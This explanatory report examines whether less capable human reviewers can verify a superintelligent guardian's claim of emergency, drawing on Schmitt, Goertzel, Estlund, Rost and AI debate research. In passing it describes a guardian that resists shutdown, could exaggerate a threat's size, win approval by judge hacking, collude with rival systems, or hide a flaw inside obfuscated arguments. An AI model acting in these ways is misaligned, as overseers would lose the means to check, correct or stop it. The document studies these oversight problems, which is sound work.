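# Whether less capable reviewers can check a superintelligent guardian's judgment that an emergency exists

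## What a guardian superintelligence is and what Schmitt claimed

A guardian superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system, far more capable than any human institution, with a mandate to protect humanity from catastrophe. Its advocates expect engineered diseases, new weapons and rival AI systems to develop faster than governments can track them. If the guardian's charter gave it modest powers in ordinary times and wider ones in an emergency, somebody would have to decide when an emergency exists. The German jurist Carl Schmitt argued in 1922 that whoever makes that decision is sovereign, even if the constitution names someone else.

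Suppose a guardian announces that a small group is days from releasing an engineered pathogen. It asks for powers its charter normally withholds, including searching homes and laboratories without a warrant and detaining people on its own assessment. A panel of humans, the reviewer, must accept or reject the claim. Its members may have AI assistants, but even together they are less capable than the guardian. If the reviewer rejects a true claim, a great many people may die. If it accepts a false one, it gives a superhuman system police powers over innocent people, and it may never find out, because a plot stopped in time can look much the same from outside as one that never existed.

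### Two proposals for a guardian

The AI researcher Goertzel made an early proposal for a guardian AI in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). He observed that technology lets ever smaller groups do ever greater damage with less money and less education, and asked readers to picture a few hundred disaffected young people with scientific training teaming up with terrorists. He proposed an AI somewhat above human level (as far above humans, he suggested, as humans are above apes), with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a very large force of robots. It would restrain dangerous technology while humanity worked out how to bring about a good "Singularity", the point at which machine intelligence far exceeds human intelligence, and it would have to cede control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. In the journal version, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the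 Singularity* (2012), he also considered a Nanny that would delay the Singularity forever.

One of Goertzel's premises is that humans will become less and less able to monitor the development of technology for themselves. This is why he wants a guardian, and also why a human reviewer would struggle to check one. The two problems are hard to separate, because people have less need of a guardian for threats they could readily confirm themselves.

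Goertzel's AI Nanny would have a strong inhibition against any action whose result a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of it in advance. Nobody polls this majority; the Nanny itself works out what informed people would think. Whether they would oppose the searches in the pathogen case depends largely on whether there is a pathogen, so a guardian that is wrong about the pathogen will also be wrong about the majority. A second restraint, a mandate to stay open to suggestions from thoughtful humans, applies to the possibility that the Nanny has misinterpreted its goals. It does not cover mistakes of fact, and Goertzel conceded that the Nanny might misinterpret this mandate as well.

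The more recent proposal is *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, a post on the forum LessWrong by an AI alignment researcher. "ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence, and the night watchman comes from political theory, where Robert Nozick popularised the idea of a minimal state that does little more than protect people from violence and theft. The post applies this idea to relations between countries. It assumes that developers have more or less solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend for them, but that the world is still dangerous, with the United States and China racing towards superintelligence and small groups able to commit major acts of bioterrorism.

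The night watchman would stop invasions, genocides and large-scale bioterror, but leave ordinary murders to national police. It would also prevent the training of rival superintelligences or audit them. To do this, it would monitor the world as unobtrusively as it could. The writer admits that a bioterrorist is harder to spot than an army massing at a border, but guesses that this will not prove very difficult. Commenters on the post were less sure. One argued that if self-replicating weapons become cheap, investigators will need to search more widely than police may now, and that people might tolerate this from AI investigators whose memories of anything irrelevant can be wiped. Another replied that a claim to be searching only for bioweapons is untrustworthy by default, and that even an honest programme sets a precedent that others will want to use.

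Several parts of the proposal look at first like a place for a reviewer:

- The night watchman resists attempts to shut it down or change its aims, except through procedures that its founders agree in advance. Amending its duties, or retiring it, would take a consensus of the world's major powers.
- Where its duties are ambiguous, a panel of humans, of AIs or of humans with AI assistance would settle the meaning, much as courts interpret statutes. Alternatively, the night watchman could simulate such a panel and follow the result.
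- As a possible modification, separate systems could share the work: one decides what must be done to keep the peace, another verifies that the action lies within the night watchman's remit, and a third acts.

None of these quite fits the pathogen case. The dispute there is over whether an engineered plague is coming, since the mandate plainly covers stopping one. A panel that interprets rules has no particular means of settling that, and major powers are unlikely to reach a consensus within a few days. The verifying system comes closest, but it can't judge whether a search falls within the remit without knowing whether the threat is real. It would have to either accept the deciding system's assessment or investigate the threat itself. If it is capable enough to investigate, humans face the same difficulty in checking the verifier.

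Both proposals give the guardian broad standing powers from the start, with no separate emergency regime. A charter that withheld the wider powers until a reviewer accepted an emergency claim would be more cautious, but Schmitt's argument threatens that kind of charter most directly.

### Schmitt on who decides

Schmitt (1922) opened *Political Theology* with a one-sentence paragraph: "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." By the exception he meant a situation so far outside the ordinary that normal law is suspended. He had little patience with the textbook definition of sovereignty as the highest power in a state, because people quarrel over who decides, in a conflict, what public safety requires and when someone has disturbed it, not over the abstract definition.

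The sovereign decides both whether there is an extreme emergency and what must be done to end it. In a foreword to the English translation, Tracy Strong points out that the German phrase for "decides on" can carry both meanings, and argues that Schmitt needed both because neither decision makes sense without the other. In the pathogen case, a guardian that declares the threat and chooses whom to detain would be making both decisions together.

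Schmitt thought that no rule could settle the first part because a general rule applies to a normal state of affairs. In his words, "There exists no norm that is applicable to chaos." Those who draft a constitution cannot foresee the details of a true emergency or what it will take to overcome one. The most they can do is indicate who may act. That person's judgment that an emergency has arrived therefore cannot follow entirely from the text. If the guardian's charter set a threshold, such as a credible threat to a million lives within thirty days, somebody would still have to decide whether a threat was credible and whether a million lives were at stake. Pandolfini's *Carl Schmitt (1888-1985)* describes this as a regress, in which a legal rule for suspending the law would need a further rule to determine when the suspension was lawful, and at some stage a person simply has to decide.

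On Schmitt's view, requiring the decider to consult someone else does not remove sovereignty. He drew on Jean Bodin, a sixteenth-century French theorist, who discussed the case of a prince who had to ask a senate or the people before setting laws aside. Bodin thought this arrangement absurd because rule would pass back and forth between the prince and his subjects. Modern constitutions do divide authority in this way, and Schmitt's example was the Weimar Republic, the unstable German democracy founded after the First World War, where he was writing. Article 48 of its 1919 constitution let the president take exceptional measures when public security and order were seriously disturbed, but the Reichstag, the parliament, could demand at any time that he end them. Schmitt saw a liberal safeguard in how the article controlled the declaration of an emergency, but he read its content as giving the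 president unlimited power once the emergency had begun. He conceded that time limits, mutual controls and lists of permitted measures could make the question of sovereignty less pressing, but he thought they could not remove it.

Schmitt also defined the exception narrowly. A police measure or emergency decree counts only if it involves unlimited authority and suspends the entire existing order. A few days of searches and detentions would not qualify, because courts would still sit and elections would still take place. His thesis applies to the guardian only if the guardian can renew its claim of an emergency at will, or can judge for itself how much power each new threat requires.

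The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt* explains that a Schmittian sovereign can exist even if the constitution doesn't recognise one, provided that some person or institution is in fact able to make the decision and enforce it. The entry also describes a distinction from Schmitt's historical work on dictatorship that fits the guardian well. A commissarial dictator, like those of the Roman republic, holds delegated power for a limited time to defend an existing constitution, while a sovereign dictator replaces the old order with a new one in the people's name. Goertzel's Nanny and the night watchman are both meant to be commissarial dictators, though the Nanny's commission could last up to two centuries. If nobody can check its reports, a commissarial dictator may stop being one without any change to its charter.

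Schmitt joined the Nazi Party in 1933, defended Hitler's killing of political opponents in 1934 and helped to drive Jewish influence out of German law. Scholars still disagree about whether his Weimar writings led to his support for the Nazis. Legal theorists also dispute his thesis, partly because the law can determine who has the authority to decide.

### What the reviewer lacks

Schmitt's president had his power because rules cannot cover every case. He did not need to know more than the Reichstag, since the deputies could also see an emergency in the streets of Berlin. Much of the argument then was about what counted as disorder, and Schmitt noted that a militaristic bureaucracy, a commercial republic and a radical party would each see public order differently. A guardian superintelligence differs in having two kinds of epistemic advantage over its reviewers.

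First, the guardian may have information the reviewer has never seen, such as intercepted messages, sensor readings and records of orders for laboratory equipment. Second, the reviewer may be unable to follow the guardian's reasoning, even with help from its best virologists, when the guardian hands over a pathogen's genetic sequence and explains that the organism would spread through the air and kill a third of those it infects.

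Disclosure can narrow a gap in information, but only as far as the reviewer can trust what it receives. Useful disclosure provides verifiable evidence, which the reviewer can confirm without relying on the party that supplies it. Independent laboratories can test a freezer of live virus, for example, but a reviewer has no such check on a transcript that exists only on the guardian's servers. Disclosure does much less for a gap in reasoning, since a reviewer may have all the relevant facts and still not see what follows from them. The two gaps also make each other worse. A reviewer who cannot follow the argument cannot tell which missing document would have overturned it, and so does not know what to ask for.

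### Three things that "checking" can mean

Humans may "check" the guardian by finding out whether its claim is true, withholding consent, or physically stopping it from acting. They can have one of these abilities without the others. For example, an expert committee may recognise a false alarm but have no power to act on it, while a legislature with a formal veto may have no idea how to use it. Under the proposals, humans deliberately give up much of their power to stop the guardian, because they cannot easily use force to halt a night watchman that blocks rival superintelligences and resists unauthorised shutdown.

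The rest of this report is mainly about whether reviewers can find out if an emergency is real, and how that affects consent. A veto is of little use to a reviewer who cannot tell true alarms from false ones. If the reviewer always agrees, the guardian decides in practice, and if it always refuses, the emergency powers can never be used, even against a real pathogen.

A good general record for accuracy also doesn't show that a particular alarm is genuine. The false-alarm rate is the probability that the guardian claims an emergency when there is none, whether through error or deceit. Suppose, for illustration, that real plots this serious arise in one month out of a thousand, that the guardian reports every one of them, and that its false-alarm rate in a month without a plot is one in a hundred. Over 100,000 months there would be 100 true alarms and 999 false ones, so only about one alarm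 in eleven would be genuine. The reviewer would have to identify the genuine alarms, and real plots are too rare for it to learn the guardian's error rate from experience.

The reviewer's procedure needs to be what computer scientists call sound and complete. It is sound if it rarely accepts false claims, and complete if it usually accepts true claims that are honestly argued. A reviewer can get perfect soundness by always refusing or perfect completeness by always agreeing, but either policy gives up the other property entirely. Achieving a good degree of both is hard when the guardian knows more than the reviewer.

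AI researchers study a general form of this problem as scalable oversight, which covers methods by which a weaker overseer supervises a stronger AI system. In one such method, debate, two AI systems argue against each other before a weaker judge. In the pathogen case, one system would argue that the threat is real and the other would look for the flaw in its argument, so the judge would only have to weigh the points they dispute. Researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer before a weaker judge. The reviewer is in roughly this position when the guardian alone presents the evidence. Experiments have to determine how much adding a second AI system helps. Both methods are open to judge hacking, which means winning the judge's approval by exploiting the judge's biases or errors instead of by being right. A guardian that had learned which details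 frighten a panel of officials could win its powers that way even if there were no pathogen.

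## Whether superior knowledge makes the guardian sovereign

A charter could give a human panel the last word on emergencies and still leave the guardian in Schmitt's position, if nobody on the panel were able to dispute what the guardian reported. The argument for this has three premises:

1. Whoever makes a finding of emergency that nobody can contest decides on the exception.
2. To contest a finding, a body must be able to assess it independently.
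3. No human body can independently assess the guardian's findings.
4. Therefore the guardian decides on the exception and, by Schmitt's thesis, is sovereign, whatever its charter says.

Premises 1 and 2 are conceptual claims about what it means to decide and to contest, so no experiment would settle them. Premise 3 is an empirical claim that may hold for some threats and not others, and it may depend on what AI assistance the reviewers have. It does not follow from the definition of superintelligence, because a guardian far better than humans at finding a hidden laboratory can still give them the address for an inspector to check.

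The argument that superior knowledge makes the guardian sovereign has two conceptual premises: contesting a finding requires assessing it independently, and a guardian whose findings no one can contest is the one who decides. Both premises must be true under the same meaning of "contest." If contesting a finding means refusing to act on it, the first premise is false, because an ignorant body can refuse without assessing anything. If it means showing that the finding is wrong, the first premise is clearly true, but the second can be false, because a panel that cannot show the guardian is wrong might still have the last word.

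### Deciding without knowing

Schmitt wrote about the authority to decide, and knowledge plays little part in his account. Dyzenhaus explains in *The Constitution of Law* that Schmitt's sovereign has to tell friend from enemy and act decisively on the distinction. Schmitt ruled out judges and parliaments because he thought they could not act decisively, not because they were badly informed, and that left the executive. On this account, if a panel's refusal actually keeps the guardian out of people's homes, the panel decides on the exception and the guardian is its adviser, even if the panel knows no virology and its refusal is a terrible mistake.

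The Roman republic is the usual precedent for separating those who declare an emergency from the person who uses the powers. The American political scientist Clinton Rossiter, whose *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948) Dyzenhaus examines, took it as his model. The Senate proposed that the consuls, the republic's chief magistrates, appoint a dictator, who then held absolute power for at most six months. Rossiter concluded that those who exercise a dictatorship should never make the decision to begin or end it. Dyzenhaus reports that *The Law of the Exception* (Ferejohn and Pasquino 2004), a typology of emergency powers, claims that an exceptional legal order alongside the ordinary one is a universal feature of the Western legal tradition outside absolutism. A charter that let a panel declare emergencies and a guardian deal with them would follow an old pattern.

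The pattern has often failed to hold. Rossiter's greatest modern example, Abraham Lincoln, suspended habeas corpus (the right to have a court examine one's detention) without prior authority from Congress, and Rossiter thought Lincoln had no alternative. Dyzenhaus objects that if the dictator judges what is necessary, Rossiter's rules become considerations for the dictator to weigh rather than limits. Van den Berge (2024) argues in *Roman Dictatorship* that even in Rome, informal restraints controlled the dictator, rather than formal legal ones.

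Those informal restraints would be hard to reproduce with a guardian. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, asks whether theories of government still hold when there is a very large gap in ability between rulers and ruled. He discusses Cincinnatus, who became dictator in 458 BC, ended a military crisis within sixteen days and resigned at once. In Rost's view, the office worked because the dictator was not vastly more capable than everyone else, belonged to a community that expected him to step down, and faced political consequences if he did not. A superintelligence would undermine all three conditions. The panel in the pathogen case would also depend for its facts on the system asking for the powers, whereas Roman senators did not need a dictator to tell them that an enemy army was in the field.

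In *States of Emergency in Liberal Democracies*, Nomi Lazar makes a broader objection to Schmitt, arguing that even the most extreme constitutional emergency powers never leave a state entirely subject to one person's will, because formal institutions are only some of the constraints on power. A human ruler, for example, needs soldiers and officials to carry out orders. This argument is also weaker in the guardian's case, since Goertzel's AI Nanny would have a large force of robots and need much less human cooperation.

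### Expertise and the right to rule

Even if the guardian knows best, it doesn't follow that it ought to rule. Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, calls the step from expertise to authority the "expert/boss fallacy" and replies to anyone who claims to know better, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Patients sensibly defer to doctors, but a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most people have never consented to their government, so political authority needs some other basis, and Estlund denies that expertise can supply it.

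According to *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012), the case for rule by the knowledgeable is that political questions have true answers, that a small elite knows them, and that those who know should rule. Estlund accepts that some people know better but denies that they should therefore rule, whereas other democrats have denied that there are true answers or that an elite knows them. Viehoff calls such a regime an "epistocracy" in *Authority and Expertise*, and Rost reads him as rejecting it on different grounds, also without doubting expertise itself. Both positions therefore apply to a guardian that really can see the pathogen.

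Estlund's reason is that people can reasonably doubt that the supposed expert is one. If following the true religion gave people the right to govern, they could govern even those who had sincerely concluded that it was false. In his view, an objection cannot block a justification if it depends on a crazy or vicious point of view, but a panel that cannot check the guardian's accuracy is not crazy to doubt it. In an exchange in Cato Unbound (2006), Estlund added that legitimate bosses can exist, but that "because I know best" would not justify rule by economists, the Pope or his own mother, even if they did know best.

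The American political theorist Robert Dahl argued against "guardianship", or rule by those who know most, and Rost regards his critique as the fullest of modern times. Dahl argued partly that no identifiable group has ever shown the knowledge and virtue that the role requires. A superintelligence might have the knowledge, and Rost concludes that the case against guardianship would then have to rest on deeper grounds, such as Estlund's. But the guardian would still need virtue, because it could know the truth about a threat and lie about it.

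Estlund's argument defeats the claim that the guardian's knowledge entitles it to emergency powers. The argument about the guardian, however, concerns whether it would control those powers in practice. Estlund leaves that open, since a system with no right to rule could still be the one whose word is enough to open people's doors.

Estlund's principle of normative consent might even help the guardian. Under this principle, a person whom it would be morally wrong to refuse an authority comes under that authority as if he had agreed to it. A guardian could tell the panel that refusing to stop a plague would be wrong, so it has their consent even if they withhold it. But Estlund confines the principle to authority and says it does not hold for coercion and other invasive actions, which would seem to exclude searches and detentions. He also applies it only to arrangements whose tendency to reach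 good decisions is publicly apparent. His model is the jury trial, which he thinks people would be wrong to reject because evidence, cross-examination and deliberation visibly help juries reach correct verdicts. The principle therefore does not apply to a guardian that nobody can check, however accurate it is.

### Keeping emergencies under law

Dyzenhaus rejects Schmitt's premise that law cannot govern an emergency. He worries about two ways of abandoning legal control. A legal "black hole" frees officials from the rule of law entirely. A "grey hole" constrains them no more in substance but has a façade of legality, and he thinks it does more harm because it lends legitimacy to lawless acts. A review panel that approved every emergency claim would be a grey hole.

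He argues that neither is inevitable. When legislators have time to plan for emergencies, they can write laws that hold officials to the same basic principles as in ordinary times, and judges can help enforce them. He admits that the judicial record is dismal at worst and ambiguous at best, since courts have often deferred to governments on national security. But he points to dissenting judges, whose opinions show that the majority could have decided otherwise. Adrian Vermeule disagreed in *Our Schmittian Administrative Law* (2009), arguing that American administrative law inevitably contains both kinds of hole and that hoping to eliminate them is utopian.

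Even if Dyzenhaus is right, a court reviewing the guardian would still have to establish facts. A law can allow detention whenever an official believes someone is dangerous, or only when the official has reasonable grounds for that belief. Under the stricter wording, a judge can test whether the grounds are reasonable, but needs evidence to do so. Dyzenhaus shows that the law can still require reasons in an emergency, but a court reviewing a superintelligence must also be able to judge the reasons it gives.

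Some legal devices require less knowledge from reviewers. Dyzenhaus describes one proposed by the constitutional scholar Bruce Ackerman, the "supramajoritarian escalator". The legislature would have to endorse a declaration of emergency very quickly and then renew it at short intervals, each time by a larger majority. Eventually a small minority could end the emergency by voting no, without having to prove that the threat had passed. A charter could make the guardian's wider powers lapse in the same way, so that a reviewing body could withhold consent even if it could not assess the guardian's findings.

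### When a veto is empty

Ackerman's minority would still have to decide how to vote. If refusing is the worse bet whenever the guardian raises an alarm, given everything the legislators know, sensible legislators will consent every time. They keep the formal power to refuse, but the guardian's report determines how they vote. This is the best reply to the point that an ignorant body can refuse. It also gives the one definition of "contest" that the argument needs, which is that a reviewer can contest a finding if evidence it can obtain could make refusal reasonable.

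A reviewer should consent to the guardian's emergency action when its expected benefit exceeds its expected harm. Let C be the harm done by acting on a false alarm, including harm to innocent people and any lasting loss of liberty. Let L be the loss that acting would prevent if the alarm is true, minus the harm done by the action itself. If p is the probability that the alarm is true, the expected benefit is pL and the expected harm is (1 − p)C. The reviewer should therefore consent when p is greater than C/(C + L).

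Suppose that the chance of a real emergency in a given period is 1%, and that the guardian raises the alarm in 95% of real emergencies. If it also raises the alarm in 1% of periods without an emergency, the probability of a true alarm in a given period is 0.01 × 0.95, or 0.0095, and the probability of a false alarm is 0.99 × 0.01, or 0.0099. The chance that an alarm is genuine, p, is then 0.0095/(0.0095 + 0.0099), or about 49%. If the guardian raises the alarm in 10% of periods without an emergency, the probability of a false alarm rises to 0.099 and p falls to 8.8%.

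| False-alarm rate | Loss averted (L) | Chance the alarm is genuine | Consent if the chance exceeds | Best choice | Evidence needed to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10C | 49% | 9.1% | Consent | About 10 to 1 against a threat |
| 10% | 10C | 8.8% | 9.1% | Refuse | Barely more than 1 to 1 in favour |
| 1% | 100C | 49% | 1.0% | Consent | About 96 to 1 against a threat |
| 10% | 100C | 8.8% | 1.0% | Consent | About 10 to 1 against a threat |

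The last column shows how strong independent evidence would have to be to change the reviewer's mind. Evidence is 10 to 1 against a threat if it is ten times as likely to turn up when there is no plot as when there is one.

When L is ten times C, the reviewers' decision depends on the guardian's false-alarm rate. They should consent to the more reliable guardian and refuse the less reliable one, though only by a narrow margin. The break-even rate is about 9.6%, so even a rough estimate of the guardian's false-alarm rate could help reviewers decide. Because the case for refusing the less reliable guardian is so narrow, almost any evidence that the threat is real should change their answer.

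When L is a hundred times C, the reviewer should consent in both cases. It should consent even if the guardian raised the alarm in 95% of periods without an emergency. An alarm would then carry no information, since the guardian would raise it just as often whether or not there was a threat. But because L is so large relative to C, the threshold for consent is only 1/101, slightly below the 1% prior chance of an emergency, so the reviewer would have reason to grant the powers before hearing any alarm.

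A guardian that wanted wider powers could therefore exaggerate the harm from a small or doubtful threat, without faking strong evidence that the threat exists. Reviewers who accepted its estimate of the harm would then conclude that they should consent. They need to check the claimed size of the threat as much as its existence, and size may well be harder to check. In the pathogen case, a laboratory can confirm that a freezer contains live virus, but whether an outbreak would kill ten thousand people or a hundred million depends on how the virus spreads and how people respond. The guardian's forecast of that may rest on reasoning the panel cannot follow.

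Reviewers also have to estimate C, which depends partly on the charter. If a needless grant of power could be impossible to take back, C might be as large as L. The threshold would then be 50%, and the reviewer should refuse even the guardian with a 1% false-alarm rate, since its alarms are genuine only 49% of the time. Narrow powers that expire quickly keep C small, which makes it reasonable to consent on weaker evidence. Ackerman's escalator is therefore useful to the guardian as well as to its critics. The calculation assumes that the reviewers' behavior doesn't affect the false-alarm rate. But a guardian that always expects consent has less reason to be careful, so reviewers may do better by committing in advance to refuse claims that lack verifiable evidence, even though this means refusing some true ones.

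How empty the veto is thus depends on the stakes, the guardian's error rate and how strong the reviewers' own evidence can be. If the reviewers can never obtain any evidence of their own, the rejoinder succeeds, and the guardian in effect makes the decision. If they can sometimes test a claim well enough to move p across the threshold, they keep part of the decision even though they know far less than the guardian.

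### Why independent checks may fail together

Rost gives a reason to expect less than one might hope from adding more reviewers, such as a court, a legislature and an auditor whose approval the charter could also require in case a panel misses a false alarm.

He considers a superintelligence with a limited constitutional role, such as monitoring threats to human survival. Human institutions can suspend or dissolve it, they must reauthorise it periodically, and lower levels of government keep every power they have not delegated. He also assumes that it at least tries to fulfil its mandate, so the failures he finds do not depend on a treacherous AI. He then assesses the arrangement on six dimensions, each of which he treats as a necessary condition:

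| Dimension | What it asks | How Rost classifies the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Does the system have a defensible claim to authority, beyond being an expert? | Needs new political theory |
| Accountability | Can people see what it does, demand reasons and impose sanctions? | Depends on present technical limits |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Depends on present technical limits, though this is disputed |
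| Non-domination | Can the governed effectively contest its power to interfere with them? | Needs new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels of government cannot? | Better institutional design might help |
| Institutional resilience | Can the wider system cope if it fails? | Better institutional design might help |

Rost first applies the dimensions to existing institutions to see how they behave when the gap in ability is modest. A central bank knows more about monetary policy than the legislators who oversee it. It may explain itself poorly, but its officials still have to testify, the public can see the inflation figures, and politicians can replace its leaders, so a weakness in one check does not disable the others.

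With a superintelligence, he argues, legitimacy, accountability and non-domination fail together because all three depend on people being able to evaluate the system for themselves. People have to understand a justification to accept it, judge performance to hold anyone to account, and recognise arbitrary interference to contest it. In the pathogen case, a panel, a court and a legislature that all work from the guardian's own file would give three approvals based on one source of evidence. A second body adds protection if it can learn something that the first could not.

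Rost also describes how emergencies can widen the guardian's role. An acute crisis creates pressure for the guardian to exceed its mandate, and the ability that makes its intervention successful also makes people likely to approve the intervention afterwards. Reviewers would then be judging its claim that an emergency existed after it had acted, when some of the evidence might no longer exist.

Much of Rost's case rests on a distinction between opaque reasoning, which people lack the tools to see, and incomprehensible reasoning, which nobody could follow even with full access. Research on interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside AI systems, may overcome opacity. Rost's example of reasoning that is only opaque is COMPAS, a program that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. Its developer kept the method a trade secret, but the statistics were simple enough for people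 to understand. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that judges could consult COMPAS, with warnings about its limits, but could not let it determine the sentence. Rost thinks this separation of advice from decision works because the judges can still form their own judgment.

He expects a superintelligence's reasoning to be incomprehensible, because its advantage comes from forms of thinking that humans can't perform. He accepts that this classification is debatable, and that if the reasoning were merely opaque, the failure of legitimacy would become a technical problem that research might solve. The argument has a further gap for emergency claims, because reasoning that no human could follow may still lead to a conclusion that humans can test. The panel can send someone to check whether a certain building holds an engineered virus without understanding how the guardian inferred that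 it does. Incomprehensible reasoning is more damaging when the claim is a forecast, such as how many people an outbreak would kill, because the panel then has nothing to inspect until it is too late.

### Replies to Rost

The philosopher Joseph Raz's "service conception" offers a way to trust an authority without understanding it. On this view, an authority is legitimate if following its directives helps people act better on reasons they already have, which they can judge from its track record. Rost calls this the most promising route to legitimacy for an AI in government, but notes that Raz limited it to cases where people can still evaluate the authority's performance independently. A superintelligence might change the world so much that nobody could say what would have happened without it, and it could anticipate and shape the measures people used to judge it.

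A guardian's track record is particularly hard to judge when it concerns emergencies. Over 100 periods with no emergency, a guardian with a 1% false-alarm rate would raise about one false alarm, and a guardian with a 10% rate would raise about ten. Reviewers could easily tell the two apart if they learned afterwards which alarms were false, but a successful intervention tends to remove the evidence they would need. Raz's reply is therefore strongest for threats that leave physical traces and for routine predictions that can be publicly checked, though success at routine predictions may not carry over to rare emergencies. A separate theory addresses how people can test the record of an expert they cannot match.

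Rost himself raises a further reply to his analysis, which assumes a single superintelligence. He says that multiple systems with different objectives, each checking the others, would change the verdict on several dimensions, particularly resilience and non-domination. He suggests that any viable proposal would need such an arrangement.

Using the earlier numbers, suppose two guardians each detect 95% of real emergencies, each have a 10% false-alarm rate, and make independent errors. Both would raise a false alarm in only 1% of periods without an emergency, and both would detect about 90% of real ones. The chance that an alarm is genuine would rise from 8.8% for a single guardian's alarm to about 48% for a joint one, without the reviewers becoming any more capable.

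But if the two guardians always make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 8.8%. Systems that learn from similar data or rely on the same sensors could well share errors, and systems that stand to gain from each other's alarms could collude. The night-watchman proposal also limits this reply, because its guardian would prevent or audit the training of rival superintelligences. Reviewers would have to be confident that the second system was independent, and they would have little reason to be if the guardian had supervised it.

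Rost also answers the objection that his result was inevitable because he took his dimensions from democratic and republican theory and applied them to something beyond human understanding. He replies that the same dimensions give mixed results for existing institutions, which a framework rigged to condemn would not. Central banks largely satisfy accountability, for example, while algorithmic sentencing partly fails on legitimacy.

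That is a fair answer, but his definition of a "radical" gap in ability is also circular. He calls a gap radical when overseers can no longer evaluate the system independently well enough to sustain the usual checks, so it is nearly true by definition that checks relying on independent evaluation fail when the gap is radical. Rost explains well what humans would lose if no human body could assess the guardian's findings, but he does not establish that a guardian's superior ability would put every finding beyond them. Whether a finding is beyond them depends on the kind of claim the guardian makes and on what a weaker reviewer can do to check it.

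## Proofs that a weak verifier can check a strong prover

Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Someone who could never solve a hard sudoku can confirm in a minute that a finished grid obeys the rules. Theoretical computer scientists have proved that a weak checker can verify the claims of a far stronger party over a wide range of problems. If those results carry over to emergency claims, then some group of human reviewers can assess a guardian's findings. But the results depend on assumptions that an emergency claim may not meet.

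### Interactive proofs

Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in the 1980s. In an interactive proof, a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier with only modest computing power that a claim is true. The verifier asks questions, usually choosing some of them at random, and accepts or rejects the claim based on the answers. The procedure must be complete and sound to count as a proof, and the soundness must hold against any prover, however clever.

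Suppose the guardian says that two vials hold different viruses, but no human test can tell them apart. The panel could toss a coin in secret to choose a vial, send the guardian an unlabelled sample from it, and ask which vial the sample came from. If the panel repeats this twenty times, the guardian will be right every time if the viruses differ as it says, but if they are identical it can only guess, and its chance of being right every time is less than one in a million. Twenty correct answers would therefore be strong evidence that the viruses differ, even if the panel has no idea how the guardian tells them apart.

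This gives the panel a way around Rost's worry about reasoning that no human could follow. But the test depends on the panel controlling the vials and the coin, and it shows only that the viruses differ. There may be no test this simple for whether one of them could start a plague.

### Debate and PSPACE

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes having the verifier listen to two strong debaters instead of a single prover. The debaters state their answers and then take turns making short statements, and the verifier judges which of them gave the most true and useful information.

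Their main theorem concerns classes of problems. A computer can answer a question in "polynomial time" if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, which is a rough standard for what is practical. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time. NP contains those whose "yes" answers it can check in polynomial time given the right evidence, such as the finished sudoku. PSPACE contains those it can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Working out who wins a board game of limited length is a typical PSPACE problem, because a computer can explore one line of play at a time and reuse the memory. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

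A polynomial-time judge who hears from one system can decide problems in NP. Irving and colleagues showed that the same judge can decide any problem in PSPACE by hearing two systems debate, if both play perfectly. Suppose the two systems, Alice and Bob, make one statement each. Alice wins if she can make a statement that survives every possible reply from Bob. Each further exchange adds another layer of "there is a move such that, for every reply", and PSPACE problems consist of exactly these alternating layers.

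They give the example of counting the primes below 2<sup>40</sup> (about 1.1 trillion). Alice states the total and how many are in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must also be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, Bob picks again, and after forty rounds they are arguing about whether a single number is prime. The judge can settle the dispute with some subtraction and one simple test.

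The debate can be short because it follows one path through a vast tree of possible arguments. If Alice had a better defence or Bob a better objection, a perfect player would have used it, so the one path is evidence about the whole tree. Irving and colleagues compare the judge to a novice watching two professionals play Go, who can't evaluate the moves but can count the score at the end.

In "AI safety via debate", Irving, Christiano and Amodei call the complexity result an analogy and do not expect real AI systems to solve everything in PSPACE. The result shows that, in principle, the judge's weakness need not limit the answers. Whether human debates would work that way depends on their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they treat as an open empirical question.

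Two systems could use the halving method to debate a long simulation by giving its state at the midpoint and arguing over whichever half contains the mistake. Irving and colleagues note that this works only if the simulation is deterministic. An epidemic depends on chance encounters, so the method is poorly suited to checking a forecast that one will kill a hundred million people.

### Obfuscated arguments

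In the prime-counting debate, Bob has to know which half is wrong. With unlimited computing power, he always does. The AI safety researcher Beth Barnes pointed out in 2020 that real systems can fail to identify the wrong half, and called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem of obfuscated arguments with an example from Barnes. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime, when it is really the product of two large primes. Using the Miller–Rabin test, both systems can quickly learn that the number has factors, but not what they are. Alice divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. Bob is confident that one of these claims is false, but to say which, he would have to factor the number, and much of modern cryptography depends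 on nobody being able to do that quickly. Bob picks a range more or less at random, Alice divides it again, and they repeat this until the judge checks a final claim, which is probably true. Alice can therefore win with a false claim even though Bob is just as capable as she is.

A guardian might do the same, perhaps without intending to. It could claim that an organism would spread through the air, and support this with ten thousand smaller claims about proteins and cells. A rival system might have good general reasons to think the organism would die outside the body, but still be unable to find the mistake. A panel that sides with the guardian whenever nobody finds a flaw will accept such false alarms, but one that distrusts every long argument will reject some true ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that obfuscation arose naturally in Barnes's empirical work, so the problem isn't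 only theoretical.

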